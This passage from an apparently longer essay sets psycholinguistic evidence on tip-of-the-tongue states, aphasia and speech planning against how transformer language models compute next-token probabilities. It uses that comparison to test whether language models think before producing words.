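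These results count against a strict sequence in which knowing a word's sound guarantees knowing its grammar. Defenders of lemmas can reply that selecting a lemma makes the word's gender available but does not ensure that the speaker retrieves it, so they would not expect a strong correlation either. This reply makes lemmas compatible with the results, but it also means that tip-of-the-tongue states provide little evidence for them. Both sides accept that people in this state often know a word's meaning and some facts about the word itself but cannot say it.

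### Why the word does not come

The most influential explanation of the failure is the transmission-deficit account, which Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues set out in 1991. They proposed that the meaning activates the word as usual, but too little activation passes from the word to its sounds because the connections between them have weakened. Connections weaken when someone rarely uses a word or has not used it lately, and they also weaken with age. Meaning is less vulnerable because many facts lead to the same word, whereas each sound depends on a connection of its own. One weak connection between facts and a word makes little difference to someone who knows, for example, that marsupials have pouches and that kangaroos are marsupials.

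Proper names are also harder to retrieve because each depends on a single connection to the person. Everything people know about a baker's work leads to the word "baker", but knowing where a colleague sits and what he works on does nothing to suggest that his name is Baker. This fits the finding that people have more tip-of-the-tongue states for names than for other words. In *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025) asked 80 adults to name famous faces and places, and linked the state to names that people had learned later in life and retrieved less often.

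If weak connections to the sounds are the problem, hearing or reading those sounds should help. Lori James and Burke tested this in 2000. When people had "abdicate" on the tip of the tongue, the researchers asked them to read aloud ten words that together contained all its syllables, including "abstract", "indigent" and "locate". People then found the missing word more often than after reading unrelated words. In later experiments described in American Scientist, the first sound alone did not help, but the first syllable did. People looking for "biopsy" were also more likely to find it after naming a picture of a motorcycle than after naming a helicopter, apparently because "motorcycle" also activated "bike". Similarly, in the case of "couch" and "sofa", a near-synonym activates its sounds even though nobody says it.

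People in their eighties have four to five times as many tip-of-the-tongue states per week as people in their twenties, according to Cleary and Schwartz. The transmission-deficit account predicts an increase with age, but older people also know more names and words that they could fail to recall. *Assessing the Utility of Predicted Brain Age for Explaining Variability* (2025) found moderate evidence that neither age nor vocabulary made a difference among healthy older adults. This doesn't contradict the comparison with people in their twenties, because the study's participants were all old, but it suggests that the increase may not be steady.

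Another explanation, the blocking account, is that a wrong word keeps people from finding the right one. People in the state often find that the same wrong word keeps coming back, and they feel that it is in the way. The psychologist Gregory Jones tested this account by giving people a similar-sounding word along with each definition, such as "axial" with a definition of "alchemy". He found more tip-of-the-tongue states, but other researchers later traced the difference to the words he had chosen to define. They found that similar-sounding words did not cause the state and could even help.

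Nate Kornell and Janet Metcalfe ran another test in 2006. If a wrong word causes the tip-of-the-tongue state, a break should help most when people have a wrong word in mind, because it gives them time to forget it. A break helped equally whether they had one or not, so it seems more likely that people come up with wrong words because they are searching. In *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, Oliver and Humphreys (2019) found that when someone got stuck on the same word again a week later, the same similar-sounding words often came back too. They interpret this as a sign that people learn their errors, so that each failed search makes the next one more likely to fail in the same way.

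Wrong words may still prolong a tip-of-the-tongue state. Reading the verb "banish" helped people find the noun "bandanna", but reading "banjo", a noun with the same first syllable, did not. For people in their late seventies and eighties, "banjo" made the word harder to find. So similar words can compete once a search has begun, even if competition doesn't usually cause the state.

### Signs and names lost after brain damage

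Deaf people who use sign language have the same experience with signs, which researchers call a tip-of-the-fingers state. In 2005 Robin Thompson, Karen Emmorey and Tamar Gollan brought on such states in users of American Sign Language. The signers could often recall the shape of the hand and where to hold it, but were less likely to recall the movement. The gap between meaning and form therefore occurs in sign as well as in speech, even though many signs look like what they mean.

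Brain damage can make word-finding difficulty permanent. People with anomia struggle to retrieve words, especially the names of things, even when some of them plainly know what the things are. Caramazza and Miozzo describe a French speaker who recognised common objects he could not name, and who spontaneously produced the correct masculine or feminine article for the noun he couldn't say. An Italian patient understood pictures and descriptions that he could not name. He gave the gender of the missing nouns almost without error, but did no better than chance when choosing between possible sounds for the same words.

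These patients provide better evidence than students do of what survives when a word is missing. A student's failure lasts a few seconds or minutes, and she usually has some of the sounds, so it is hard to say how much of the word she is still using to hold on to the idea. The Italian patient seems to have had none of the sounds, and he still knew what he was looking at. But in semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, people lose the concept along with the word. Only careful testing of what a patient understands can show that the concept has survived the loss of its name.

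### Whether the feeling is an inference

On what researchers call the direct-access view, people feel close to a word because they have retrieved part of it. On the rival view, the person infers from something about the question that the answer must be in memory, and so feels that she is about to recall it, whether or not she has retrieved anything.

*Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval* (Ball, 2025) reviews the main evidence that people infer the tip-of-the-tongue state. In 1993 Metcalfe and colleagues had people learn pairs of words and later gave them the first word of each pair as a cue for the second. People reported more tip-of-the-tongue states when they had seen the cue more often, but not when the link between the two words had been strengthened, so a familiar cue was enough. In 1998 Bennett Schwartz showed that people sometimes report the state for questions that have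 no answer, such as the name of the currency of a country that doesn't exist. They can't have retrieved part of the word, because there isn't one. Rousseau and Kashur (2021), in *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*, found that people report more of these states in small groups than alone, perhaps because they assume that several people are more likely to remember something than one.

*On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience* (Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary, 2023) presents the most direct challenge. According to Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion*, students in the experiments tried to answer 80 general-knowledge questions with one word each. When they failed, they said whether the answer was on the tip of their tongue and reported anything they could about it, such as its first letter, number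 of syllables or what it sounded like. In one experiment, students with a word on the tip of their tongue offered such information five times as often as other students who had failed to answer.

But their guesses were mostly wrong. Across several experiments, about 11 percent of the first letters they guessed in a tip-of-the-tongue state were right, compared with 8 percent outside it. Their guesses about sounds and syllables were no better in the state than out of it. Yet the students believed their guess was right 58 percent of the time when they were in the state, compared with 7 percent when they were not.

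Part of the disagreement with older studies comes from how they counted correct guesses. Suppose people guess 50 first letters in 100 tip-of-the-tongue states and get 5 right, and guess 10 in 100 other retrieval failures and get 1 right. They are then right on five times as many questions in the tip-of-the-tongue state (5 percent against 1 percent), even though 10 percent of their guesses are right in both cases. Cleary and Schwartz note that most studies counted per question, so people in the state could have scored higher just by guessing more often. They could also have scored higher by guessing common letters, which Brown and McNeill did not allow for.

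This is a good objection to much of the evidence on first letters, but it does not apply to gender. In the Padua experiment everyone had to choose masculine or feminine, so people in the tip-of-the-tongue state could not gain by answering more often. Counting only positive states might still have inflated the result, since someone who had guessed "feminine" may have been reluctant to accept a masculine noun as the word she was after. But even with the negative states included, people in the state chose correctly 429 times out of 632, or 68 percent, compared with 51 percent for words they said they did not know, so they did know something about the missing nouns.

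The American students may have known fewer of the answers. In earlier research that Scientific American cites, people later shown several options picked the correct answer 55 percent of the time if they had been in a tip-of-the-tongue state, and 42 percent if they had not. So in almost half of these states, they could not identify the right answer when they saw it. If the students in the newer experiments were similar, they often had no stored word to partly recall. But the Italian speakers in Padua could name about 81 percent of the nouns straight away, which suggests that they knew most of the rest as well.

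Anne Cleary, the senior researcher on the American experiments, suggests that the question itself feels familiar, which signals that searching memory is worthwhile. On this view, people produce letters and similar words because they are in the tip-of-the-tongue state, whereas the older view held that producing them causes the state. Cleary, McNeely-White and colleagues (2020), in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue State as a Form of Access to Information*, treat the feeling as useful in itself, since test-takers can use it to decide how to answer. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* (2023) also presents inference as the current explanation of the feeling.

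The two views can both be right. In 2011, Schwartz and Metcalfe proposed that the failure to retrieve a word and the feeling that it is close have separate causes. When a search fails, the person uses whatever it has turned up to judge whether to keep searching, and judging that she should produces the feeling. On this account, ordinary retrieval explains why the word is missing, and inference explains why she is so sure that it will come. This fits the evidence better than either view alone, but it leaves open exactly what she bases the judgement on.

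### From one missing word to thought without words

People who use the tip-of-the-tongue state to argue that language models do not think need more evidence than the feeling of knowing a word. Schwartz's volunteers felt sure that they knew the currency of an imaginary country, so people can have that feeling when there is no word to find. But the woman at the party can also point to her colleague, say what he works on and reject "Dave" as his name. She could do all this even if she had never learned his name and only thought that she had. She and the anomic patients show that people can still know what they mean after failing to find the word for it.

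The laboratory evidence for this is less direct than it seems, because the usual method supplies the meaning. Brown and McNeill's experimenters told students in words what to express, so the students did not have to work it out themselves. Ball instead had people study pairs of uncommon words, then gave them one word of a pair as the cue for the other, so the cue revealed nothing about the missing word's meaning. People who reported a tip-of-the-tongue state were better than people who had simply forgotten the word at picking out a word that sounded like it, but no better at picking out one related in meaning. Words learned a few minutes earlier may behave differently from a colleague's name. Still, the experiment suggests that people can feel a word is on the tip of their tongue when they remember more of its sound than its meaning, which is the reverse of the usual picture.

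The tip-of-the-tongue state is also a questionable example of thought before word retrieval. The Italian speakers already knew the noun's gender, which is a fact about the word and not about the object it names. On Levelt's theory, they had selected the lemma and were missing only the form. On Caramazza's, they had reached the word's grammar by another route. Either way, word retrieval had partly succeeded. Stronger evidence that people in this state know something about the word therefore makes the state less useful for showing what they had in mind before they started looking for it.

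The woman is missing only one word, and she can still use others to think "the man who sits by the window" while she looks for his name. A student who can't recall "sextant" may have learned what a sextant is from a sentence much like the definition she has just heard. She still has the idea of the instrument without its name, but we can't tell from this whether she could have formed the idea without language, or whether she could combine several such ideas into a plan or an argument if she had no words. In a message, a speaker usually says something about a thing, for example that the colleague has just joined the team, but the experiments test only whether she can name the thing.

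So the tip-of-the-tongue state supports the part of premise 1 that distinguishes knowing what one means from finding a word for it. It gives much less support to the idea that a whole thought is finished before the speaker finds any words for it. To test that idea, researchers need to give reasoning tasks to people who have lost far more than a single name, such as those with severe aphasia.

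## Whether human thought is complete before the words come

The idea that people think before they find their words contains two claims. The first is that thought is separate from language, so someone could reason with hardly any language. The second is that a speaker finishes her thought before she starts putting it into words. The evidence for the first claim is much better, and most of it comes from people with severe aphasia.

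### Reasoning with very little language

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and had been severely aphasic for at least three years. The men heard or read sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and did no better than guessing when they had to choose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man.

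The researchers then gave them arithmetic problems in which order and structure matter in a similar way. The men had to tell 60 ÷ 12 from 12 ÷ 60 and work out expressions such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where ignoring the brackets gives 24 instead of 6.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures | 60/66 | 61/66 | 60/66 |
| Naming pictures aloud | 0/60 | 0/60 | 1/60 |
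| Naming pictures in writing | 24/60 | 0/60 | 2/60 |
| Understanding spoken sentences like the one about the lion (guessing gives 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Subtraction | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Expressions with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

The men got about a quarter of the 192 bracket problems wrong, but they ignored the brackets and worked from left to right in only seven. S.O., a former university professor, is the clearest case of calculation without word retrieval, since he could not name a single picture in speech or writing. But he still understood most single words, and he calculated with written digits, which are symbols too. His results show that arithmetic doesn't require grammar or the ability to produce words, but not that he was thinking without symbols of any kind.

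Other patients have kept other abilities. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* describes a patient known as PH, whose grammar was badly damaged but who could still work out what a person wrongly believes, and what one person thinks another believes. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logic in two people with severe aphasia, who saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. One, aged 50, did better than healthy people of the same age, and the other did about as well as his age group. Both conveyed some of the rules with numbers, symbols and gestures.

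The older of the two was S.A. again, by then 78. He and P.R. also took part in a 2021 experiment, so much of this evidence comes from a handful of people whom researchers have tested for two decades. One clear case is enough to show that an ability can survive without most of language, but not to show how many people with aphasia would do as well.

### The language network during other tasks

Researchers can use brain imaging to study the same question in healthy people. They first locate a person's language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Then they measure how strongly those areas respond during other tasks. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the results and reports that the network is largely inactive while people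 do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or consider what someone else is thinking. Other areas, some of them right next to the language network, handle these tasks.

Logic is a difficult case because people usually meet logical problems in words. Kean and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of verbal problem. Both began with a premise like "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." In the easier kind, people are told that the block is large and judge whether it follows that the block is not yellow. In the harder kind, they are told that the block is yellow and judge whether it follows that it is not large. Both kinds take about the same amount of reading, so any extra brain activity during the harder kind should come from the reasoning. The language network showed little or no extra activity.

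Judging whether a pictured event is plausible, however, does engage the language areas. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) showed healthy volunteers drawings of events, such as a policeman arresting a criminal or a criminal arresting a policeman. The volunteers judged either whether the event was plausible or which way the drawing was moving across the screen. Their language areas responded more when they judged plausibility than when they judged movement, but less than when they read sentences about the same events. Fedorenko and colleagues include judgements about events among the tasks that do not engage the language network. That claim is too strong given this result, which comes from a study Fedorenko worked on.

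The exception matters because working out who did what to whom is close to preparing a message. The volunteers may have been describing the drawings to themselves, but they may not have needed to, since S.A. judged 91 percent of the drawings correctly and P.R. 85 percent, compared with 96 percent for healthy people of their age. When the two men had to match the same drawings to sentences, they scored 61 and 46 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the language areas are active in this task, but people can do it fairly well without them.

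*Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* raises the possibility that the patients' brains reorganised after injury, in which case S.A. might now calculate in a way that healthy people do not. Imaging of healthy volunteers largely answers this objection to the patient studies for arithmetic and logic, but not for events, where healthy people do seem to use their language areas.

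### Where people with aphasia reason worse

Aphasia has been linked to worse reasoning in a larger group of patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports on 60 people who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. On a test of arranging pictures to tell a story, the people with aphasia scored 35 percent and the others 61 percent, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and the size of the injury. On a test of spotting what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning, the scores were 49 and 69 percent, but this difference was not reliable after the same adjustments. The researchers conclude that language supports complex reasoning, possibly because people talk themselves through a problem.

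The contrast between the two tests is weaker than it looks. By the published norms, five of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired at ordering pictures and seven at spotting what was missing, so slightly more people were impaired on the test that requires less reasoning. Scores on the ordering test correlated only modestly with speech comprehension (0.27) and not reliably with object naming. If reasoning depended on retrieving words, we would expect those scores to correlate with naming.

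A stroke can also damage reasoning and language together simply because the brain areas involved are close together, which is how Fedorenko and colleagues explain such cases. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* cites an earlier finding, consistent with either explanation, that damage to one region of the left frontal lobe is associated with both poor comprehension and poor arithmetic.

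These adults all lost their language long after they had learned to reason, so their cases can't show whether people need language to learn to reason. Baldo and colleagues also tested Chelsea, a deaf woman who got hearing aids and was first exposed to language at 32. She did well on many visual and spatial tests but poorly on those that required reasoning. However, someone who grows up without language also misses most of what other people could have taught her. Fedorenko and colleagues point to deaf children with little or no access to language who still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some of these skills develop late. Language probably helps people become good reasoners, and perhaps helps them with hard problems later, without being the medium they reason in.

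### Starting a sentence before it is ready

A thought can be separate from language and still be unfinished when the speaker starts talking. In 2000 Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock tracked the eyes of people describing drawings of simple events. People can tell what is happening in such a drawing within a few tenths of a second. But someone describing bees stinging a man looks at the man for about a second before saying "A man", and then at the bees while saying "is being stung by". Each look lasts about as long as it takes to find the name. The speaker apparently starts the sentence before having the word "bees".

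Griffin and Bock concluded that speakers first grasp the event as a whole and then put it into words piece by piece. This counts against the idea that speakers have a finished sentence before they start talking, but they could still have a finished message. To count against a finished message, an experiment has to show that speakers start talking before they know what they are going to say.

In 2002, Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets tested whether people finish working out what to say before they start speaking. They had people answer sums aloud, sometimes in a sentence such as "The answer is fifty-eight". When people could take their time, harder sums made them start later but did not slow their speech, so they had presumably finished calculating before they spoke. When they had to start before a deadline, harder sums made them start later and also take longer to say the sentence. They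 seem to have been still working out the answer while they said the first words.

Sarah Brown-Schmidt and Michael Tanenhaus found something similar in a 2006 study where people described one of several shapes to a partner. If there were two triangles, the speaker had to mention the size. Speakers who looked at the other triangle early tended to say "the small triangle", while those who looked later said something like "the triangle, the small one". In the second case, they had begun to speak before the size became part of their message.

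Where people happen to look can affect even what they make the subject of a sentence. Lila Gleitman and colleagues showed people pictures such as a dog chasing a man. Just before each picture, a flash too brief to notice drew their eyes to where one of the two characters would appear. People became more likely to begin with that character. If the flash was where the man would be, for example, they were more likely than otherwise to say that the man was running away instead of that the dog was chasing him.

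How far ahead people plan varies. *Back to the Future* (Upadhye and Futrell, 2025) reviews evidence that speakers sometimes prepare words roughly in the order they say them and sometimes retrieve a later word early, especially one the sentence's structure depends on, such as a verb. Planning far ahead means holding words in memory, so people do it less when their memory is under load.

Their own study looks for traces of this planning in recorded telephone conversations. One speaker said "you simply have to take accumulate your sick leave", replacing a common word with the one that fitted. Upadhye and Futrell collected 773 such corrections and asked which properties of a word make it likely to come out by mistake. To measure how much the later words reveal about a word, beyond what the earlier ones already do, they used

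log p(word | earlier words, later words) − log p(word | earlier words)

and estimated both probabilities with a small language model trained on conversations. In one sentence a speaker said "the soviet military" and changed it to "the soviet government", before going on to talk about it rolling over and disappearing. The measure is 0.86 for "government" and 0.25 for "military". Since these are natural logarithms, the later words make "government" about 2.4 times as probable as it was, and "military" only 1.3 times.

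Across all the corrections, words that followed easily from what the speaker had already said were more likely to come out by mistake, and words that fitted what came next were less likely to. Upadhye and Futrell infer from this that two pressures act on speakers, one towards whatever is easy to say next and one towards what they are planning to say. The first finding is good evidence that a speaker's own words can pull her away from what she means. The second is harder to interpret because the speakers said the rest of the sentence after correcting themselves, so it would fit the corrected word even if they had planned none of it. The measure is also symmetrical, so it does not show whether the later words influenced the earlier one or the reverse. The study also does not test whether there was a message, because the researchers assume that one lies behind both the earlier and later words.

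### Dennett's competing words

In Levelt's theory, a component called the conceptualizer carries out conceptual preparation and passes the message on to be put into words. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that this leaves the hardest part unexplained. If the message already contains everything the speaker means, something inside the conceptualizer must have determined that meaning, and we need to know how. Dennett mocked the idea of a "Central Meaner", an inner agent who knows exactly what to say and leaves the wording to other parts of the mind.

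He suggested instead that when someone speaks, many words and phrases come up, many of them unsuitable, and compete to be used. At the same time, various half-formed things the speaker might want to say compete for words. The two adjust to each other until some combination wins, and part of what the speaker meant is settled only then. Suppose the woman at the party wants to say something nice about her colleague, and the phrase "he keeps us all sane" occurs to her. She says it and means it, but she may never have had that opinion of him until she thought of the phrase.

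In Dennett's competition, the concept is still open and an attractive word can change it, whereas in WEAVER++, the computer model in which *goat* competes with *sheep*, the concept SHEEP is fixed from the start.

One reply is that Levelt's theory already lets words affect thought. Speakers monitor their inner speech, and if a phrase gives them a new idea, they can prepare a new message that includes it. The stages then run several times, but each run still begins with a message. This defence is reasonable, but the more rounds a sentence takes, the less its message resembles a plan that existed before the words.

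Self-correction is a more serious problem for Dennett. The man who changed "take" to "accumulate" must have been comparing "take" with something other than the word "accumulate", which he had not yet said and may not yet have found. The philosopher David Rosenthal, one of Dennett's critics, holds that a sincere statement expresses a thought that the speaker has independently of saying it. If he is right, we would expect corrections like this one. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state reject wrong words in the same way. Dennett can accept all this, since he allows for contents that don't yet have words. He denies only that they always form one definite message before the search for words begins.

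The two accounts are difficult to test against each other, because most experiments supply the message that the speaker has to express. Someone naming a drawing of a sheep knows what she means before she says "sheep". Levelt's account fits that task well, and Dennett's is more plausible for conversation, where people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. But Roelofs and Dell built working models that predict how long people take to speak or which mistakes they make, and Dennett offered no such model.

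Watumull goes further than Dennett in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues. He argues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. If that were true of thought in general, S.O. should not have been able to work out the expressions with brackets.

### Thinking for speaking

The psycholinguist Dan Slobin suggested that language shapes a message in a more limited way. He argued that people preparing to talk pay attention to whatever their language requires them to express or makes easy to express. He called this "thinking for speaking."

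Slobin and his colleagues had children and adults tell the story of a wordless picture book about a boy, a dog and a lost frog. In one scene the boy falls out of a tree while wasps chase the dog. The fall is over in a moment, while the chase goes on for some time. English and Spanish have verb forms for that difference, and speakers of both, even young children, usually marked it. Hebrew and German have no such regular forms, and their speakers mostly left the difference out, though they could have expressed it in other ways. Speakers of all four languages had seen the same pictures but apparently prepared different messages about them.

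In 2008 Anna Papafragou, John Hulbert and John Trueswell tracked the eyes of English and Greek speakers watching short animations, such as a man skating towards a snowman. English verbs tend to express the manner of movement (skating), and Greek verbs often express the path (approaching). When people were about to describe what they saw, English speakers looked early at the skates and Greek speakers at the snowman. When they only had to watch and remember, this early difference disappeared. The effect of language seems to begin when someone prepares to speak, as Slobin proposed.

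*Neurolinguistic Relativity* describes Gary Lupyan's broader proposal that a category's name, once learned, feeds back into perception and makes things with the same name look more alike. This would affect people even when they aren't planning to speak. But Slobin's narrower claim already complicates premise 1, because it implies that the message depends on which words are available, even though the message doesn't yet contain them.

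### Reports of thoughts without words

People can also say whether they think in words. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives volunteers a beeper that goes off at random during the day. They note what was in their mind just before each beep, and he interviews them about it within a day. One woman had been wondering whether the friend who was giving her a lift would come in his car or his pickup truck. She was sure of this, but reported no words and no image of either vehicle. Hurlburt calls such experiences unsymbolized thinking. In a 2008 study he ran with Christopher Heavey, 30 students reported them at about 22 percent of the beeps, almost as often as inner speech.

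The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about their disagreement, doubts that people can describe their own experience so reliably, even just after having it. Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, suggests that people may infer from the situation what they must have been thinking, and mistake this inference for something they observed. A woman waiting for a lift could easily conclude that she had been wondering about the car. Volunteers in tip-of-the-tongue experiments make this kind of mistake when they feel close to a word that doesn't exist.

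Hurlburt answers that many of his volunteers begin by insisting that they always think in words, and are surprised by what they find. Their surprise is some evidence that they aren't just repeating their own theories, but they may still be inferring on the spot what they experienced. Even an accurate report would show only that the woman was not aware of any words. Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique have proposed that unsymbolized thinking is inner speech that stops early, after the person has settled the content but before the words acquire any sound. On that account, her wordless thought would be an early stage of producing a sentence. S.O.'s arithmetic is far better evidence than these reports, because it doesn't depend on what he believed about his own mind.

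### What premise 1 can still claim

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Premise 1, which was that a person settles what to express and then retrieves words for it. A speaker usually has some grasp of what she wants to express that is distinct from the words she is about to say. This grasp guides her choice of words and lets her reject the wrong ones. But it may be incomplete when she starts, her language influences what goes into it, and the words she finds can change it.

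The aphasia studies also count against premise 3, which places thought in the step of deciding what to express. S.A. could still reason, and he worked out the rule for a list of numbers without preparing to say anything. Conceptual preparation, the first stage of speaking, draws on reasoning but is not the same thing, so a system might lack that stage and still be able to think.

Under the weaker version of premise 1, the stage claim can't rest only on the fact that a language model begins a sentence without a complete message, because people do that too. The claim now has to be that nothing in the model plays the guiding role, so that no content beyond the next word affects which words the model chooses or makes the wrong ones less likely.

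## How a language model arrives at its next word

To find out whether a language model has any such content, we need to know what happens between the input text and the output token. Almost all current chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Suppose we give one the unfinished sentence "The farmer sheared the".

### From text to a score for every token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens. Suppose it splits "sheared" into "she" and "ared", so that the model receives five tokens: "The", "farmer", "she", "ared" and "the". The model looks up each token's list of numbers in a table, and this list is the first activation at that position. In Llama 2-7B, a model with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. At this point the numbers for "she" are the same as for the pronoun.

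Every layer then updates the activations in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions, so that "ared" can take something from "she", and the final "the" can take something from "farmer" and "sheared". The second step, a small network called an MLP, transforms the activation at each position separately. Both steps add their results to what is already there:

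h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at one position after layer ℓ. Each layer adds to this activation instead of overwriting it, so what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

To choose the next token, the model uses the final activation at the last position, which is "the". It stores another list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. It multiplies the activation by each token's list, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's score, or logit.

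### Softmax and the Luce ratio

Scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the model turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature, usually somewhere near 1. If only three tokens had scores worth considering, the calculation might look like this:

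| Token | Score | exp(score) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| goat | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| llama | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, then repeats the process. A lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and as T approaches zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, and changing it does not affect the scores.

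If we set a word's activation equal to the exponential of its score, a_i = exp(z_i), softmax at T = 1 is the Luce ratio that WEAVER++ uses to select lemmas. The probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the same as those of a speaker's candidates when she named the drawing of a sheep.

Softmax also resembles Dell's rival model of speakers, which selects the most active word after adding some noise. Drawing a token from the softmax probabilities gives the same results as adding random noise to every score and taking the highest, provided that the noise follows the Gumbel distribution. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) uses this equivalence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that softmax is also identical to the model of consumer choice that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Because the same formula describes shoppers as well as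 speakers, its use in language models is weak evidence that they retrieve words as people do.

The shared formula does not produce the same choices in people and language models. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that when about three in four people completed a sentence with the same word, a language model gave that word a probability of only about 0.25, spreading its probability more evenly across possible words.

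### Where the likeness ends

In WEAVER++, the ratio alone doesn't determine the word. If *goat* is selected for the concept SHEEP, the program rejects it and tries again. A language model has no such check after the draw, so "The farmer sheared the" will continue with "goat" three times in ten. This is acceptable because nothing in the sentence identifies the animal. But if the task were to name the animal in a drawing of a sheep, answering "goat" three times in ten would be a very poor result. A model that names things reliably must therefore score the right word far above the others before the draw, whereas a speaker in Levelt's theory can tolerate closer competition between words because she checks the result.

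WEAVER++ also starts from a concept, whereas a language model starts from text. To use anything like a concept, the language model would first have to derive it from the text. The softmax formula doesn't show whether this happens, because it doesn't describe how the model computes the scores.

The output is also different, because a lemma belongs to a whole word and a token is only a piece of spelling. "Ared", for example, has no grammar or meaning of its own. Selecting a token also settles how that piece is written, so a text model needs no later stage to recover a word's form or arrange its sounds.

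Softmax also gives no naming time. In Roelofs's model, overhearing "goat" makes a speaker slower to say "sheep". If an earlier mention of goats raised the score of "goat" in the table from 1.10 to 1.79, the probability of "sheep" would fall from 0.6 to 0.46, but the language model would still run through the same layers before producing a token.

However, there may be something like a time course across the layers. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked models for the capitals of places where another city is bigger, such as Illinois, whose capital is Springfield, not Chicago. They applied each model's final scoring step to the activation at every layer to see which city scored higher. In OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, the bigger city scored higher on average in the middle layers, and the capital scored higher in later layers.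 In GPT-2, the smallest model they tested, the bigger city scored higher throughout, while in Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, the capital did.

The researchers also had 56 people type the answers, and recorded how long they took and how often they pressed backspace. Across this and other tasks, adding measures of what happened between the layers to the final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. Many of the individual correlations were close to zero, and bigger models did not always predict people better. The results suggest that some questions are hard for both people and models. They don't show that a layer corresponds to a stage of speaking, and the researchers did not try to match the two.

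Finally, a transformer uses the same layers for the text it receives and the text it produces. Marklová and colleagues found that a request to write a poem and a request to rate it lead to different probabilities for the same tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this difference was largest at the start of the poem and then faded, so the lines already written came to matter more than the request. In two of the other four models, it did not fade. The difference was also small everywhere. In Llama, the probabilities under the two kinds of request still had a correlation of about 0.97 or more, and the researchers say it is unclear how much we can learn about people from a difference of that size. People link an ambiguous pronoun to the subject of the sentence more often when they interpret it than when they write a continuation. In a 2025 study that Marklová and colleagues cite, Suet-Ying Lam and colleagues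 found that some large models also showed this difference, but more weakly, and that it could vanish or reverse when the wording of the prompt changed.

### Three ways to look inside

Hu and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. A model normally turns only its last activation into token scores. The logit lens does this with an activation from any layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no training, and its output is easy to read. But *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the top-ranked token at one layer may not keep that rank in later layers, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

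One reason is that the early layers needn't store information in the format that the scoring step expects. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared both kinds of lens on eight models. In the early layers, the corrected lens ranked the model's eventual token first at 20 to 35 percent of positions, compared with about 1 percent for the plain logit lens. A researcher with only the logit lens might have concluded that those layers contained nothing about the next word. Even a corrected lens can miss things. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) concerns function vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change which task it performs. These vectors change the task even though researchers can't read the task's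 answers from them with the logit lens.

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some property from activations. For example, they might give it thousands of activations from the position just before a noun, each labelled with whether the noun names an animal, and test it on new sentences. If it does well, the activations contain information about whether the next word names an animal. However, a flexible enough probe can learn almost anything, so researchers also train one on random labels. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time with the real labels and 60 percent with the random ones, the 30-point difference is better evidence than the 90 percent.

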